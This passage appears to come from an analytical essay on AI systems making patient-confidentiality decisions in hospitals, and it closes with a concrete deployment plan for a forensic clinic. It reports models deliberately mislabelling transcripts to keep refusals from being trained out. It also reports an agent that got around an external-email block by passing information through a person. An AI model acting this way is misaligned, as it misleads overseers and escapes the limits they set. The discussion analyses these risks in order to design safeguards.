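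Real doctors aren't fully independent, since they share guidelines and prejudices. A developer can also correct one system everywhere at once, which is much harder with 1,000 doctors, but somebody has to notice the mistake first. If ten doctors in a thousand are wrong, comparing their decisions with their colleagues' can reveal the problem. Comparing a thousand copies of one system can't, because they all make the same mistake. The human standard should therefore cover the chance of a widespread failure as well as the average error. Shaw and colleagues would also excuse a machine's behaviour until it has had time to learn its society's values, but hospitals that make allowances for trainees also supervise them.

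### Is agreement evidence?

Shaw and colleagues also propose having many agents learn from one another until they converge on common moral principles. In the simplest version, each agent keeps moving towards the average of the others. If one starts out 90% confident that a disclosure is permissible and another 30% confident, they both end up at 60%, whether or not it is permissible. Convergence shows that the agents' verdicts will be stable, and so easier to predict, but not that they are correct.

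Agreement is strong evidence when the parties reach it independently. Suppose five independent systems, each right 80% of the time, give the same verdict on a case where either verdict was equally likely to be right beforehand. The odds that they are right are 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. If four of them copied the fifth, the odds are only 4 to 1. Agents designed to learn from each other are much closer to the copying case.

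Shaw and colleagues recognise that groups in a society may have incompatible principles, and that an average of them could suit nobody. They therefore let each agent trust others according to how moral their actions seem by the agent's own principles. But this can lead an agent with bad principles to ignore the agents that could correct it. Suppose an agent expects a moral colleague to make a certain disclosure 10% of the time and an immoral one 50% of the time. After it sees a colleague make two such disclosures, its trust in that colleague falls from 50% to about 4%, even if the colleague was right.

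A model can also pick up faults from training data with no visible moral content. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a GPT-4.1 model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. The researchers had it generate sequences of numbers and removed those containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Another model could still become misaligned when trained on the remaining sequences.

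### Ways to limit the risk

A hospital can restrict the system to the domain where it has evidence, such as routine requests at the general practice. The hospital then gives up whatever good the system might have done elsewhere. Someone also has to check that each request belongs to the domain, which can require reading the whole file because some requests only look routine at first.

The system can also abstain and refer unfamiliar cases to people. A very cautious system would do so whenever two rules that fit its training cases disagree. With no inductive bias, it would refer every unlabelled case, so the teacher has to narrow the candidate rules first. If only the short rule and the target rule remain, they disagree about 6.25% of the possible cases, and a person's answer on one of those cases settles which rule is right. *CoinRun* (2023) suggests this approach for the video game, where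 the agent would show a human the possible goals and the human would choose one. The approach fails if the right rule isn't among the candidates.

How well abstention works also depends on the system using it. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which an AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. They told the models that the correct label, "non-compliant", would be used to train such refusals out of future models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the wrong label 82.2% of the time. When it was explicitly allowed to decline, this fell to 26.7%, but none of the Claude models tested gave the correct label under those instructions. A system whose judgment is in doubt therefore shouldn't be the only one deciding which cases to refer.

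Fixed constraints avoid this problem if separate software enforces them. For example, the hospital could block every message to an outside address until a doctor approves it. But the block would also stop messages that should go out, such as one sent at night when a patient has threatened his wife and no doctor is answering. Constraints may also cover less than they seem to. In the whistleblowing case, the block stopped the agent from sending external email, but the agent found a person to send the information instead.

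Another approach is to correct the system case by case. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) propose a "shield" that filters an agent's possible actions using a list of reasons, some ranked above others. In their example, a robot delivering a package must wait if someone is on a narrow bridge and must rescue anyone who is drowning. When it can't do both and hasn't learned which matters more, it picks at random. If it waits, a "moral judge", who may be a human, tells it that it should have rescued the person because they were drowning. The robot then ranks that reason above the one it acted on.

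When applied to confidences, the system might start with "the patient objected, so keep the secret" and "a third party is in danger, so warn them". After one correction, it ranks the warning higher. It will then warn people even when a gentler remedy exists, until someone corrects that too. The result resembles the decision list for the target rule, and people can read it, but the system may learn each line only after a mistake that harms a patient. The method also cannot yet handle inconsistent corrections, such as two doctors ranking the same reasons in opposite orders. Baum and colleagues leave that problem, and any evaluation of the method, to future work.

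### A decision for the forensic clinic

Suppose the forensic clinic receives 1,000 requests for disclosure a year, and a doctor needs half an hour for each. The hospital group doesn't know whether its system learned the short rule or the target rule. A reasonable plan would be to use the system only where both rules permit disclosure.

| Requests per year | What the system may do |
| --- | --- |
| 600 with explicit consent or a legal requirement | Release the relevant records, once it has passed a test on such cases from the clinic |
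| 300 with neither, where silence endangers a third party and no gentler remedy exists | Alert a doctor immediately and release nothing |
| 100 others, and anything the form doesn't cover | Refer to a doctor and release nothing |

A clerk, not the system, should confirm that there is a signed consent form or a court order. Separate software should block all other releases. The clinic also needs a doctor on call, because the block is dangerous if nobody responds to an alert.

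For the test, the ethics committee would label 300 cases from the first row, which takes 300 hours. If the system makes no mistakes on them, its error rate on such cases is probably below 1%, or fewer than six wrong releases a year. The plan would save doctors 300 hours a year, so it would take a year to make up for the time spent labelling. Letting the system decide everything would save another 200 hours a year, but if it had learned the short rule, it would wrongly keep silent in 300 cases a year in which someone was in danger.

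The committee should judge the 300 cases from complete files, because consent may mean something different at this clinic. A detained patient might sign because he thinks refusing will delay his release, and the form has no question about that. If the committee finds such pressure is common, a doctor should handle the first row as well, and the system should be used only at the general practice.
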